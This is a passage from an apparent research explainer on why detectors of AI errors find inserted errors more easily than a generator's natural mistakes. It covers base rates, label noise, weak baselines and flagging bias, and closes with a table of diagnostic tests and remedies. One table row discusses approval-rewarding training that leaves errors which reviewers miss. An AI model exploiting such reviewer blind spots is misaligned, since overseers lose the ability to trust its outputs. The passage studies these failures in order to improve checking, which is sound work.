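The base rate alone can account for a fall in precision this large. A detector with 40% recall and a 5% false alarm rate would have 89% precision on equal numbers of buggy and correct functions, but only about 4% on He and colleagues' final test set for wrong variables, which has 336 buggy functions and 61,539 correct ones. The base rate can't explain the earlier 56-point fall in recall, because recall doesn't depend on the number of correct functions. The detector was worse at finding the real bugs.

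This effect is larger because the errors that survive the first check are harder to detect. Suppose the 100 draft errors came from 1,000 answers and each check has a 10% false alarm rate. The first check catches 74 errors and raises 90 false alarms, so its precision is 45%. The second check catches 9 of the 26 remaining errors and raises about 97 false alarms, so its precision is 8%.

Label noise can hide a gain or create a false one. Many studies of factual errors have labelled answers as right or wrong by how many words they share with a reference answer, using a score called ROUGE. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared these labels with GPT-4o mini's judgements, which agreed much better with people's. One detector scored answers by how improbable their words were under the generator. On Mistral 7B's answers to real search queries, its AUROC was 0.852 with the ROUGE labels but only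 0.584 with GPT-4o mini's. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy, another detector, rose from 0.769 with the ROUGE labels to 0.832 with GPT-4o mini's.

Weak baselines usually make a gain look larger than it is. In the same study, simple measures of answer length sometimes matched or beat semantic entropy. One reason is that word overlap depends on length, so a long answer could count as wrong even when it contained the right fact.

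A bias towards flagging can also make a detector look better than it is. Eslamloo and Roy gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro one version of a Java method at a time, and both were right about 69% of the time. They correctly passed only 41.2% of the repaired methods, which implies a recall of about 97% and a false alarm rate of 58.8%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, though, because a repaired method can still crash in the same way somewhere else.

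But measurement doesn't explain every gap. In the Sudoku experiment, a program could determine exactly which moves were wrong, and recognition rates don't depend on the base rate. Qwen still recognised 94% of the inserted errors and only 8% of its natural mistakes.

### Telling the explanations apart

To find the cause, a team can keep the detector fixed and change one thing at a time. The table has separate entries for two variants, inserted errors in unrepresentative places and training that rewards approval, because they need different tests.

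| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector learned traces of insertion | Have the inserting model also rewrite correct passages without changing their meaning | The detector flags many of the harmless rewrites | Vary the insertion methods, include harmless rewrites, and finish training on natural mistakes |
| Inserted errors fall in unrepresentative places | Insert the same types of error where the generator usually succeeds and where it often fails | Recall is lower where the generator often fails, and training on natural mistakes raises it without new information | Train on on-policy errors |
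| The detector lacks the generator's missing knowledge | Supply the relevant facts without revealing whether the answer is right | Recall rises with the facts but not with longer reasoning | Add search, references or a better-informed model |
| Natural mistakes survived the generator's checks | Insert errors into drafts, let the generator revise them, and test the detector on the errors that remain | Recall is much lower on the surviving errors than on the full set of inserted errors | Add a different kind of check from the generator's own |
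| Training for approval left errors that reviewers miss | Compare mistakes on the same problems before and after that training | Recall falls more for reviewers like those used in training than for unrelated detectors | Keep some detectors out of training and reward verified correctness |
| Checking is as hard as solving | Supply all the facts and compare problems that the detector can and can't solve | Recall is low for both inserted and natural errors on problems it can't solve, but rises with longer reasoning | Allow more reasoning, split the work into smaller steps, or use an exact checker |
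| The measurement hides the gain | Keep the verdicts, correct the labels by hand, and compare informedness with that of simple baselines | The gap between inserted and natural errors shrinks although no verdict has changed | Report recall and false alarm rate with the base rate, and audit the labels |
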